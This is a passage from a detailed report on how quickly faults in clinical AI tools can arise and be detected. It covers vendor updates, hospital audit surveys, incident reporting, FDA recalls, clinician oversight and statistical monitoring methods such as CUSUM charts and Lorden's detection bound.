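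Developers can avoid some of these surprises by building a tool on one dated version of a model and testing the next version before moving to it. Zhang (2026) points out in *Same Name, Moving Target* that the name GPT-4 has covered several dated versions in the API. Accuracy on a test of recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 versions. ChatGPT's ordinary chat window didn't let Baskaran and colleagues choose a dated version, so they couldn't tell which one they were testing.

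### A faulty update at 759 hospitals

The CrowdStrike outage shows how widely an automatic update can spread, although it didn't involve AI. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to millions of Windows computers at once, and those that installed it crashed.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used scans of US hospitals' internet addresses that were already running to detect ransomware attacks. It found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%) immediately after the CrowdStrike update. It classed 239 of the 1,098 affected services as patient-facing, including fetal monitoring and access to health records and medical scans. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than 48 hours. Repairs were slow because staff had to fix each affected computer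 by hand.

The scans ran every two and a half to three hours, so they can't show how many minutes the update took to spread. Tully and colleagues also observed the hospitals from outside and didn't measure harm to patients. Other causes may explain some of the disruptions but can't explain most of them, because one set of scans, which tested connections to record systems, found 128 failures that day, compared with an average of 6 a day over the previous two weeks.

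An AI fault could spread as quickly as the CrowdStrike update and take much longer to find. Staff notice immediately when a computer crashes, but a wrong risk score can look just like a correct one.

But many clinical AI tools don't update everywhere at once. Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied began using it between August 2023 and November 2024, after tuning it to their own patients. A fault in one hospital's tuning would not automatically have spread to the others. A closer parallel to CrowdStrike would be a set of tools that all use the same foundation model under a name, where the version behind that name can change without notice.

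### Tools that act without approval

An agent that places orders could do damage faster than a tool that only gives advice. Suppose an agent renews 60 prescriptions an hour and, after an update to the hospital's drug list, starts doubling the dose of a drug that 5% of these patients take. It would write three wrong prescriptions an hour. If a pharmacist checked its work only at the end of an eight-hour day, it would already have prescribed the wrong dose to 24 patients. Doctors also make dosing mistakes, but a group of doctors is unlikely to make the same one for every patient on a drug.

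An agent's actions can also affect the data it uses later. The hypothetical sepsis model, for example, treats an order for a lactate test as a sign that a doctor suspects sepsis. If an agent ordered the test because of a high score, the order could push the score higher and lead to further tests. Each step might take only minutes, and the record would appear to show growing evidence of sepsis even if the patient's condition hadn't changed.

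Note-writing tools could spread errors in a similar way, though more slowly. In TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026*, Ashish Atreja, a former chief information officer at UC Davis Health, warns that wrong information may stay in a patient's note if the clinician doesn't correct it. Holly Wiberg, an operations researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that staff reuse these notes to prepare insurance claims, check medications and plan later visits. One mistake could influence several decisions by people who never heard the original conversation.

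These concerns come from expert opinion and reasoning about how the tools work, not from a documented clinical incident with dates and patient numbers. The risk also depends on how much freedom a hospital gives its agents. Jonathan Kron, who runs the blood-test company BloodGPT, tells TechTarget that AI shouldn't change a record or trigger care without a clinician's approval. Under that rule, an agent can't treat patients faster than clinicians can approve its orders, although a busy clinician might still approve a wrong one.

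### Locked tools and slow drift

A sceptic could object that most authorised AI devices are probably locked, and that most measured drift is slow. Good evidence supports the second point, including the sepsis model that got only modestly worse over most of a decade. Even language models can change gradually. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), the share of their answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025.

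But locking a model doesn't protect it from changes in the data it receives, such as those that followed the X-ray upgrade in Scotland. Locking can even prolong a mismatch if the patients or equipment change and nobody adjusts the tool. Epic's original sepsis model dates from 2018, and many organisations were still using it in 2025.

The studies of slow drift also can't rule out brief faults. A comparison of average accuracy in two periods almost a decade apart would hardly register a data feed that failed for six hours, and Merkow and colleagues' 30-day averages would reveal little about a fault that lasted one afternoon. These studies show that the underlying decline is usually gradual, but a hospital would need daily or hourly data to know how often its tools fail suddenly.

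Current evidence suggests that upstream changes and new releases can alter a tool's output within minutes or hours, and that agents could harm patients just as quickly if they act without approval. A change in the patient population is more likely to take weeks, even in a pandemic, and ordinary drift tends to take months or years. The evidence that fast changes have harmed patients is much weaker. Mia's output didn't affect anyone's care, GPT-4o's fault appeared in a general-purpose chatbot, and the danger from clinical agents remains mostly hypothetical. These cases support the premise that a clinical AI tool could become unsafe quickly, but they don't show how often a typical hospital should expect a sudden fault.

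Unlike slow drift, the fastest changes often begin on a definite date, when somebody installs or edits software. A hospital can check the tool that same day if it is told about the change, but OpenAI's users had no advance notice of the GPT-4o update.

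## How long people take to find a fault

If nobody tells a hospital that a tool has changed, its staff have to notice the effects. A committee may find them when it reviews the tool, someone may file an incident report, or a clinician may question a strange output. The argument for continuous monitoring depends on the assumption that these routes usually reveal a fault only after it has done much harm. There is good evidence that all three are patchy. Their speed is harder to establish, because measuring the delay requires knowing when the fault began.

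### How often hospitals check their tools

The best figures come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government analysis of a survey that the American Hospital Association ran between April and September 2024. About half of the hospitals responded, typically through their chief information officer. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences between hospitals that responded and those that didn't, and estimated that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic record system. The term covers risk scores and similar models, including older statistical ones.

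Hospitals that used such models were then asked what share of them somebody had evaluated with the hospital's or health system's own data. The question covered accuracy, bias and "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring". The 2024 figures rest on 1,587 hospitals:

| Type of evaluation | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
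| After deployment | 58% | 20% | 18% |

This survey has produced two figures for the share of hospitals that check their models after deployment. Chang and colleagues' headline figure is 79%, which includes hospitals that had evaluated only a few of their models. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, give 58.1%, which matches the share that had evaluated all or most of their models. The lower figure is more useful here because a fault can begin in any model.

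Hardly any hospitals said that none of their models had been checked after deployment, but nearly one in five didn't know whether anybody had checked them, even though the person answering was supposed to be the one who knew most about the hospital's software. Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. These hospitals may not know whom to call when a tool goes wrong.

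The survey didn't cover how often hospitals did these evaluations, so its percentages can't be used to estimate detection delay. A hospital that had tested its sepsis score once, a month after switching it on, could give the same answer as UC San Diego, where the COMPOSER team recalculates accuracy every two weeks. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, asserts without giving a figure that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. This claim and the survey results could both be true if most hospitals check a tool once and never again.

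*AI Governance in Health Information Practice* (Stokes and Houser, 2026) suggests quarterly audits of software that helps staff assign billing codes. That is roughly the 90-day cycle from the earlier illustration, so the average delay in finding a fault would be 45 days at best.

Some hospitals probably take much longer than others to find a fault. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 62% of those in multi-hospital systems had evaluated all or most of their models after deployment, compared with 38% of independent hospitals. So had 81% of for-profit hospitals and 48% of those owned by state or local government. The hospitals reported this themselves, so the figures can't show whether for-profit hospitals check more thoroughly or just answer more confidently.

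AI tools that read medical images may get even less attention. *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2025) reports that about a quarter of hospitals used FDA-cleared AI imaging tools in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. Practice may have improved since then.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a short blog post published that November, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. The post doesn't name the review, so the claim remains unconfirmed. Even if the count is right, the papers may have left out how the hospitals supervised the tools. Yesil also concludes that there was no monitoring after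 launch, which doesn't follow, because a hospital can monitor a tool automatically without giving clinicians a formal role.

### More tools than reviewers can handle

Reviews become less frequent when the number of tools grows faster than the number of staff who check them. Jon McManus, chief data and AI officer at Inova Health in Virginia, says in TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* that Inova has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more a month. Mount Sinai in New York has more than 100 live uses of AI and developed about a third of them itself. Inova used to track its AI in Word documents and spreadsheets. Its vendors supplied performance reports, but each covered a single feature, so staff struggled to compare tools across the organisation.

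Suppose a hospital starts with 70 tools and has enough staff to re-examine ten a month, so that it reviews them all in seven months. If it added 12 tools a month for a year, it would have 214, and the same staff would need more than 21 months. The average wait between the start of a fault and the next review would rise from three and a half months to almost eleven, even though nobody had decided to review tools less often.

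Hospitals can reduce the workload by concentrating on the tools that could do the most damage. Many AI features only help with billing or scheduling, and a yearly check may be enough for those. Mount Sinai has a separate assurance lab that tests higher-risk tools before deployment and monitors them afterwards. But even one tool can take a lot of work, because staff may need to map how clinicians use it, design an evaluation, run the tests and set up the monitoring.

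Automation doesn't remove this work, at least at first. Inova is moving its tools onto a monitoring platform from the company Signal 1, and McManus says adding tools took roughly six to eight weeks. At its current rate, Inova would acquire another 17 to 22 AI features in that time. The work should get faster, because Inova and Signal 1 have since agreed on standard measures that McManus says cover about 95% of what a typical tool needs. But Inova helped develop the platform, so it isn't a neutral judge. Mount Sinai is still testing whether the platform can match its existing process with less staff time.

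Other health systems are also short of staff and equipment for testing. The Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a Pittsburgh health system, and the research company KLAS interviewed 27 US health care leaders in May and June 2026. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports that 92% of the organisations that had deployed outside vendors' AI had evaluated it, but only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated place to run tests. Eleven of the 27 named a shortage of money, time or skilled people as a main obstacle. They also disagreed about what "validation" means. Some meant checking that the tool fits into daily work, while others included watching accuracy and drift over time, so a hospital could truthfully say it had validated a tool without ever having looked for drift.

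It may also be unclear who should look for faults. In Chang and colleagues' survey, 74% of hospitals held more than one person or group accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. Several reviewers can catch more faults than one can, but each may assume that another is checking. *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes some teaching hospitals where a single person decides whether to adopt a model and there are no consistent requirements for evaluating it. The checks may well stop if that person leaves.

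### Incident reports

To report an incident, someone has to realise that something went wrong and connect it to the tool. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper based on discussions with health systems, developers and regulators, explains why both steps often fail. Patients and families are often the first to notice harm in ordinary care, but most don't know that an AI tool was involved. Clinicians may not know either, since the software can be built into the systems they use every day. Frequent updates can also change a tool's risks without its users hearing about it.

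A missing warning is especially hard to report. For example, a broken data feed might give a patient with sepsis a falsely low risk score. No alert appears, the patient gets worse, and the team starts antibiotics several hours late. If anybody files a report, it will probably describe the late antibiotics and not the missing alert, because the nurse didn't know she should have received one.

Wrong outputs that people do notice can look like ordinary mistakes. In the earlier example of a tool that handles 400 cases a day, the fault raised errors from 20 to 28 a day. If staff reported one error in 50 and always named the tool, the hospital would receive about 12 reports a month before the fault and 17 afterwards. A patient safety officer could easily attribute the increase to chance, and could not tell from any single report whether the fault had caused the error.

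Incident reports work better for faults that cause bizarre errors. A single note describing the wrong patient's operation could prompt an investigation the same day, while a monitor that tracks averages might miss it. Joyce and colleagues recommend collecting reports of near misses too, because near misses happen more often than injuries and can expose a weakness before anybody is hurt.

Hospitals can also make it easier to connect a safety report to an AI tool. Some require an AI specialist to review every report that might involve one. Joyce and colleagues suggest adding an AI flag to the existing reporting form, and perhaps a thumbs-down button for outputs that seem strange. These changes would probably shorten the delay, though they do little for patients whose alerts never appeared, and the white paper doesn't measure how much time they would save.

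### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls provide some of the few dated records of faults in medical AI. Lee, Kramer and colleagues studied the 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised through November 2024. They found that 60 of the devices had been recalled, in 182 recall events, and that 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, according to a summary in Mirugwe's *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026). The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delays or loss of function, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

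These figures measure the time from authorisation to recall, which isn't necessarily how long makers took to find the fault, because a fault can begin after authorisation. If a device was defective from its first day in use and was recalled 11 months later, patients were exposed for about 11 months. If an update in the tenth month caused the defect, the delay was only a month or so. More than half of the recalls came over a year after authorisation, and some of those faults may have been old and others new.

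The 43% may also be slightly higher than the long-run figure, because devices that the FDA authorised shortly before the study ended had time for an early recall but not a late one.

Many of the early recalls may be due to limited testing before launch. Mirugwe states that 96.4% of AI devices in the US reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which relies on similarity to an existing device, without evidence from clinical trials. For many of these devices, hospitals would then be the first to see how they perform on new patients. Some of the faults would have been present from the start, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a working tool can fail.

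The other 890 devices may have undetected faults, since a recall requires somebody to find the fault first. Joyce and colleagues point out that many AI tools for documentation and administration fall outside the FDA's authority, so faults in those tools wouldn't show up in device recalls.

### Clinicians at the point of care

Clinicians see a tool's output long before an auditor does, so in principle they could find a fault within minutes. A BMJ Future Health article (2026) notes that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them, but it calls this approach fragile. Clinicians who are already short of time and attention have to supervise software whose reasoning they often can't see.

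Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation and overlook evidence against it, makes people less likely to notice a change in the tool. A doctor who might have questioned a colleague's reading of an X-ray may accept the same reading from software. Alert fatigue has the same effect, because staff who have seen too many false alarms stop responding to alerts, including correct ones.

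Most of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in the Boston study were false, which can lead to alert fatigue. Mirugwe cites a finding that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. Some staff may have read an alert and acted on it without acknowledging it, so fewer than 87% of alerts may have been ignored. Still, if most alerts get no recorded response, a hospital can't rely on its nurses to report a slight drop in the alerts' accuracy.

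Individual clinicians could miss some faults even if they recognised every error. Suppose 40 clinicians share the 400 daily cases from the earlier illustration, so that each handles ten. Each would see five errors in ten working days before the fault and seven in the same period after it. Few people would conclude from two extra errors in a fortnight that the software had changed. Somebody who collected the observations of all 40 clinicians would see the total rise from 200 to 280, which would be hard to dismiss as chance.

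Clinicians are better at noticing too many alerts or recalls than too few. Nurses' complaints, for instance, led the University of Michigan to pause its sepsis alerts. Radiologists would probably also have noticed the Scottish mammogram reader's jump in recalls, since each extra recall would have meant more work for them. If a fault had halved the number of sepsis alerts, the nurses might have been relieved. Yet too few alerts can be worse than too many when a tool is meant to catch dangerous conditions.

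Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that regulators rely far too much on clinicians to catch an AI tool's mistakes, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. Most clinicians lack the time or expertise to judge an AI recommendation, and researchers have found that they often fail to spot a flawed or biased model even with explanatory tools designed to expose the problem. The hospitals with the fewest AI specialists depend most on their clinicians to oversee the software, and those clinicians may be the most rushed.

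In the long term, Price proposes testing tools with minimal oversight from clinicians. If a tool is safe only when an expert corrects it, this should reveal that before the tool reaches a clinic without experts. Until then, he wants hospitals to give clinicians narrow, clearly defined checking duties, along with training and support.

This would make the evidence for a tool more reliable, but it would do little about later faults. A tool can pass a test on its own in January and go wrong after a scanner upgrade in June. Price proposes that experts check random samples of a tool's work once it is on the market. Unless those checks are frequent, they have the same delays as any other periodic audit. His critics could reply that an imperfect safeguard is still worth keeping. A doctor may miss a subtle error in a risk score but still notice that a healthy patient has the highest score on the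 ward.

Clinicians can check AI-generated text more effectively if they write their own version first. *Beyond Time Saved*, a paper on evaluating AI that writes clinical notes, recommends that clinicians pick about one visit in 20 and write or dictate a short note before reading the AI's. Comparing the two can reveal what the software routinely leaves out, such as the patient's social circumstances or own account of the illness. These omissions are easy to miss when reading only the AI's note, because the text is fluent and nothing is obviously missing.

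The method can be slow for a clinician working alone. If a fault made the software omit an allergy from 5% of notes, a doctor who saw 20 patients a day and checked one note would need 20 working days on average to find the first omission, and might then take it for a one-off. If 30 doctors did the same and pooled their results, they would find one or two omissions on the first day, on average. These numbers are invented, but hospitals could probably get much more from clinicians' observations by collecting them in one place.

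### What a slow review can find

Periodic audits are least suited to sudden faults in heavily used tools. They do better with faults that don't appear as a change. A monitor usually compares a tool's recent behaviour with an earlier period, so it can miss a flaw that has been there from the start.

Price describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where it was developed but failed elsewhere. It had learned features of the X-rays that reflected the hospital's physical environment rather than the patients' illness. A monitor at a second hospital could have recorded steady, poor performance for years without raising an alarm if it was set to detect only a decline. To find the fault, someone had to ask why the algorithm worked in one place and not another.

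Timing also seems to affect how well the Epic Sepsis Model performs. Mirugwe cites a study by Kamran and colleagues in which the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. This fell to 63% with data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Mirugwe concludes that the model had learned to detect doctors' suspicion instead of the illness. That may go too far, because patients also tend to be sicker, and so easier to identify, by the time a doctor orders a culture. But the drop matters a great deal to a hospital that bought the model for early warning, and daily monitoring of the 87% figure alone would not have revealed it.

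Audits can also examine groups of patients that nobody thought to monitor. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a tool may stay accurate overall while getting worse at one hospital, on one generation of equipment or in one group of patients. Mirugwe gives the example of a tool with 92% accuracy overall and 74% in one subgroup. If that subgroup made up 5% of patients, its poor results would lower overall accuracy by only about one percentage point, from about 93% to 92%. Joyce and colleagues treat such gaps as a patient safety issue, because a sepsis model that underestimates risk in non-white patients could delay their treatment.

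A monitor can track subgroups if someone specifies them. But small groups produce few cases, and a hospital that monitors dozens of them will get false alarms by chance. An auditor can combine a year of data, look for patterns and then read the charts of the patients involved. For a rare condition, a hospital may need at least a year to see enough cases to judge the tool.

Independence matters most when the people who run a tool don't want to find a fault. A team that spent two years building a sepsis model may set a lenient threshold for performance alarms or explain away a month of poor results. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to keep the group that oversees a tool separate from the group that deploys it, with no shared members if possible. An outside reviewer can also question the labels. If a sepsis tool's alerts influenced the labels, a monitor that uses them will overstate the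 tool's accuracy, however fast it runs. A clinician who reads a random sample of charts without seeing the tool's scores could judge which patients had sepsis.

People also have to find the cause, although they needn't wait for a scheduled audit to do so. In the Scottish study, a chart of recall rates would have shown that something had changed at each X-ray unit, but not that new software was the cause. A hospital with only the chart might have retrained the AI mammogram reader or switched it off, when it only needed separate thresholds.

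Some causes become visible only when several hospitals compare results. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, told Fierce Healthcare that health systems had nowhere to share common measures of how a model performed locally (*CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*). The coalition planned to add such results to a national registry. If accuracy fell at one hospital, staff there might suspect their own data, but if other hospitals reported the same drop that month, the vendor's latest release would be a more likely explanation.

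A monitor built to detect changes will probably miss at least three kinds of fault that a good audit could find: flaws present at launch, problems in groups or situations that nobody chose to measure, and mistakes in the monitoring itself. None of these justifies waiting a year for an audit. A flaw present at launch harms patients from the first day, so the best time for the audit is before the tool goes live. Hospitals can also turn an auditor's discovery into a routine measurement. Once a reviewer has shown that a sepsis score performs worse before doctors order a culture, the hospital can track its performance at that stage every week instead of waiting for the next audit to see whether the problem has grown.

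## The shortest time in which a monitor can detect a fall in accuracy

A continuous monitor can record each result as soon as it has a label, but it needs enough results to distinguish a fault from chance variation. In the earlier example of a tool with 400 cases a day, a fault raises the error rate from 5% to 7%, or from an average of 20 errors a day to 28. Without the fault, the tool would still make 28 or more errors by chance on about one day in 20.

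Guan and colleagues describe a simple rule that raises an alarm whenever performance drops below its baseline by more than a set margin. If the hospital applied this rule daily and set the alarm at 28 errors, it would catch the fault in about two days but get about 18 false alarms a year. Setting the alarm at 34 errors would cut false alarms to fewer than one a year, but catching the fault would take about a week.

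### How a CUSUM chart works

The daily rule wastes information because it forgets yesterday's errors. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, carries evidence forward from one case to the next. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954, and it became a standard tool for quality control. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, set out the method, which looks like this for a clinical tool:

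1. Choose two error rates, one for the healthy tool and one for the fault the hospital wants to catch.
2. Score each labelled case by its log-likelihood ratio: ln(probability of this result if the tool is faulty ÷ probability if it is healthy).
3. Add the score to a running total.
4. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero.
5. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

With error rates of 5% and 7%, each error adds ln(0.07/0.05) = 0.336 to the total, and each correct result subtracts 0.021, so about 16 correct results cancel one error. The healthy tool gets 19 cases right for every error, so its total keeps falling back to zero, while the faulty tool gets only about 13 right for every error, so its total tends to rise. Without the reset at zero, a year of good results would build up a large negative total, and the errors from a new fault would have to cancel it before the monitor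 could detect the fault.

The arithmetic is simpler for a large fault. Suppose a sepsis tool normally catches 80% of cases and a fault cuts this to 20%. Each miss scores +1.39 and each catch −1.39, so staff could keep the chart by adding one for a miss and subtracting one for a catch, never going below zero. If the alarm is set at five and the first eight sepsis patients after the fault are a catch, two misses, a catch and four misses, the count goes 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the alarm sounds at the eighth patient.

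On average, this chart would take just under eight sepsis cases to detect the fault. If the tool were working properly, the chart would raise a false alarm about once every 2,265 cases. Setting the alarm threshold at four would detect the fault after about six cases, but would raise a false alarm once every 560 cases.

### The limit on detection delay

Every monitoring rule has to trade speed against false alarms. In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden worked out how good the trade can get. His result gives this approximation:

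cases needed ≈ ln(false-alarm interval in cases) ÷ Kullback–Leibler divergence per case

The false-alarm interval is the average number of cases between alarms when nothing is wrong. Its natural logarithm measures how much evidence the monitor must collect before an alarm. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average evidence that each case provides once the fault has begun, which is the same as the average CUSUM score. If the error rate changes from a to b, it equals:

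b × ln(b/a) + (1 − b) × ln((1 − b)/(1 − a))

The table applies the approximation to three invented examples, each with about one false alarm a year. That is about one every 146,000 cases for the first tool and one every 1,040 sepsis cases for the other two.

| Fault | Divergence per case | Cases needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate rises from 5% to 7%, 400 labelled cases a day | 0.0038 | about 3,160 | 8 days |
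| Sepsis sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, 20 sepsis cases a week | 0.028 | about 245 | 12 weeks |
| Sepsis sensitivity falls from 80% to 20%, 20 sepsis cases a week | 0.83 | about 8 | 3 days |

The monitor also has to wait for the labels. If the label for the first tool is whether the patient returned to hospital within 30 days, the total delay is 38 days. With a four-day wait, the minimum for COMPOSER's labels, the small fall in sepsis sensitivity would take almost 13 weeks to detect and the large one about 7 days. The wait therefore adds little to the time needed to detect a small fall in sensitivity for a rare condition, but it more than doubles the time needed to detect a sudden collapse. For a screening tool whose labels take 39 months to arrive, waiting for them accounts for almost all of the delay.

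Other kinds of data can provide far more evidence per observation. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies Lorden's limit to detecting when a language model starts making things up. Each token provides about 3.5 units of evidence, roughly 900 times as much as a case in the first example, so the theoretical minimum delay is only one or two tokens.

### How good the approximation is

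Lorden's formula becomes accurate only as the false-alarm interval grows very large. It overestimates the minimum delay for small faults. The daily rule at the start of this section detected the first fault in about a week, so the formula's 8 days can't be the true minimum.

The formula goes wrong because a chart that moves in tiny steps takes a long time to reach any threshold by chance. A threshold of ln(146,000) = 11.9 would produce a false alarm only about once every 300 years, so the hospital could set it much lower. A better approximation for small steps comes from solving this equation for h:

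e^h − h − 1 = false-alarm interval × D₀

D₀ is the average evidence against a fault that each case provides when the tool is healthy (0.0034 in the first example). The number of cases needed is (h − 1 + e^−h) ÷ D₁, where D₁ is the divergence in the table. This gives about 1,390 cases, or three and a half days, for the first fault and about 88 cases, or just over four weeks, for the small fall in sepsis sensitivity. The large fall still takes about 8 cases. The rest of this section uses this better approximation for delays in detecting small faults.

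In the worst case, no other rule can improve on these times without more false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) cites a proof that CUSUM is exactly optimal for Lorden's version of the problem, whatever false-alarm interval the hospital chooses. In that version, a rule is judged by its average delay when the fault starts at the least favourable moment, as *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains. The proof assumes that the hospital knows the error rates before and after the fault exactly. In practice, the hospital must estimate the first from past data and guess the second.

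Overestimating the size of the rise can be worse than underestimating it. A chart designed to catch a rise from 5% to 7% would also catch a rise to 50%, though it would need roughly 40 cases, compared with about 14 for a chart designed for the larger rise. But a chart designed for a rise to 50% might never catch a rise to 7%, because at that rate its total still tends to sink towards zero. Wang and Xie describe two remedies: running several charts at once, or using a method that searches for the most likely size of the rise. The search takes more computing, but this is probably not a problem for a hospital with 400 cases a day.

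The detection delay depends far more on the size of the fault than on the hospital's tolerance for false alarms. In the first example, making false alarms ten times rarer would add only a day and a half to the delay. If the error rate rose to 6% instead of 7%, the delay would almost triple, to 10 days.

Auditors face the same limit if they rely on the same labels. A quarterly audit needs at least as many cases as a CUSUM chart to detect a small fall in sepsis sensitivity. But a chart that takes a month or more to detect the fall is much less of an improvement on the audit than one that takes three days.

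### Small hospitals, rare conditions and subgroups

A hospital with 40 cases a day instead of 400 would need about 20 days to detect the rise from 5% to 7%. Small hospitals are also less likely to have a statistician who can set up the chart.

Rare conditions cause a similar problem in hospitals of any size, because a monitor can measure sensitivity only in patients who have the condition. In the Boston study of the Epic model, 33 of every 1,000 hospital stays involved sepsis. At that rate, collecting 88 sepsis cases would take about 2,700 stays.

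Monitoring more things leads to more false alarms. If a hospital runs 50 charts for different subgroups and measures of accuracy, and each raises one false alarm a year, together they would raise about one a week. To limit the total to one a year, the hospital would have to set each chart to raise one every 50 years. For a chart that covers all 400 daily cases, this stricter setting adds only two or three days to the detection delay.

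Splitting the patients into subgroups delays detection much more. A subgroup that makes up 5% of patients provides only 20 cases a day. With the stricter setting, its chart would need about 80 days to detect the rise from 5% to 7%. The hospital has to decide in advance which groups are worth monitoring separately.

### Repeated looks at the same data

Many hospital analysts would use an ordinary significance test instead of a CUSUM chart. A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when the tool's accuracy has not fallen. If the hospital tested each day's cases separately, it would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. Testing all the data since launch every day would produce false alarms more slowly, but the chance of at least one would keep rising as long as testing continued.

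One solution is to limit the total chance of a false alarm. The hospital might, for instance, accept a 10% chance of any false alarm over two years and assign a small part of that 10% to each look. Statisticians call this alpha spending.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, want hospitals to frame all monitoring of predictive tools as formal hypothesis tests. They cite a review that found a plan for surveillance after launch in only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA. Under their proposal, a hospital first tests whether its data have changed. If so, it tests whether the tool's performance has fallen by more than an agreed margin, τ:

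- Null hypothesis: performance before − performance now ≤ τ
- Alternative: performance before − performance now > τ

If the hospital finds such a fall, it looks for the patients most affected and collects more labels from them.

The margin, τ, is probably the most useful part, because someone has to decide beforehand how large a fall would matter to patients. Without it, a busy hospital can collect so many cases that even a trivial fall becomes statistically significant. A hospital can also test against a fixed minimum, such as 75% sensitivity, to guard against a slow decline in which each period differs little from the last.

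The basic tests compare one batch of cases with another, so a hospital that repeats them every week still has to correct for repeated testing. For hospitals with many monitors, Dolin and colleagues point to methods that limit the share of alarms that are false. They argue for an approach and list open problems, including scarce labels and gradual decline, but they don't show how quickly the approach would find faults in a working hospital, and they don't cover language models.

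### When treatment changes the label

A chart can mislead even with plenty of labels, because doctors who respond to an alert can change the patient's outcome. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. If doctors prevent half of these cases, only 20 patients deteriorate, and the tool's positive predictive value appears to be 20% instead of 40%, although the tool is working as before. If doctors come to trust the tool and treat more of the patients it flags, its apparent accuracy will fall further and may set off an alarm.

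The bias can also go the other way, as when an alert prompts the very cultures and antibiotics that count as evidence of sepsis.

In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and the FDA looked for a way to run a CUSUM chart despite this problem. They proposed monitoring only the patients who didn't receive the extra treatment, since the alert hadn't altered their outcomes. These patients tend to have low scores, so their overall accuracy would be misleading. The chart instead tracks calibration, for example whether about 30% of patients given a 30% risk have the outcome.

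This works if doctors decide whom to treat using only the score and other recorded information. If they also use unrecorded information, such as how ill a patient looks, it can still work as long as the resulting bias stays constant. The bias then affects the results before and after a fault equally, so the change is still visible. A hospital can't fully check either condition from its own data.

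The team's simulations show that doctors' trust in a tool can delay the detection of a fault. In one version, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the fault mainly affected high-risk patients, detection took much longer than when doctors ignored the tool, because few of the affected patients went untreated. Trust made little difference to detection time when the fault affected low-risk and high-risk patients alike.

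The team also tested the method on past records of surgical patients at UCSF. They trained a model to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, locked it, and ran the chart on patients from mid-December 2019 onwards. The chart began to rise around May 2020 but didn't raise an alarm until roughly half a year later, even though the team had accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm. The dataset had only 2,434 patients, which probably explains some of the delay. The method also assumes that outcomes are known immediately. That is reasonable for nausea after surgery, but many other outcomes take much longer to appear, which would delay detection further.

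The choice of what to measure also affects the delay. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors could respond to a high risk by booking a follow-up appointment. The researchers compared three ways of judging the model:

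- whether its overall predictive values stayed above a minimum
- whether they stayed above a minimum in each chosen subgroup
- whether its predicted risks were too extreme in any subgroup

They tried each with ordinary hospital data and with data from patients they had randomly assigned to follow-up or no follow-up. They also ran a naive chart that ignored the effect of treatment.

The naive chart was the fastest when the fault affected everyone, but among the slowest in some other situations. It was fast in the first case partly because treatment had already lowered the model's apparent positive predictive value before the fault began. Checking for overly extreme risks was consistently the most sensitive of the methods that allowed for treatment. But this check can also raise an alarm about a model that was poorly calibrated from the start, and its result is harder to explain to a doctor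 than a fall in predictive value.

Random assignment sped up detection when the fault involved patients who received follow-up, but slowed it when the fault involved those who didn't, because it left fewer patients without follow-up. For the most sensitive check, it made little difference. A hospital might therefore do nearly as well with ordinary data if its records include the reasons for treatment. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of predictions that influence their own outcomes, also lists a method for telling whether the tool or an outside cause has changed the data.

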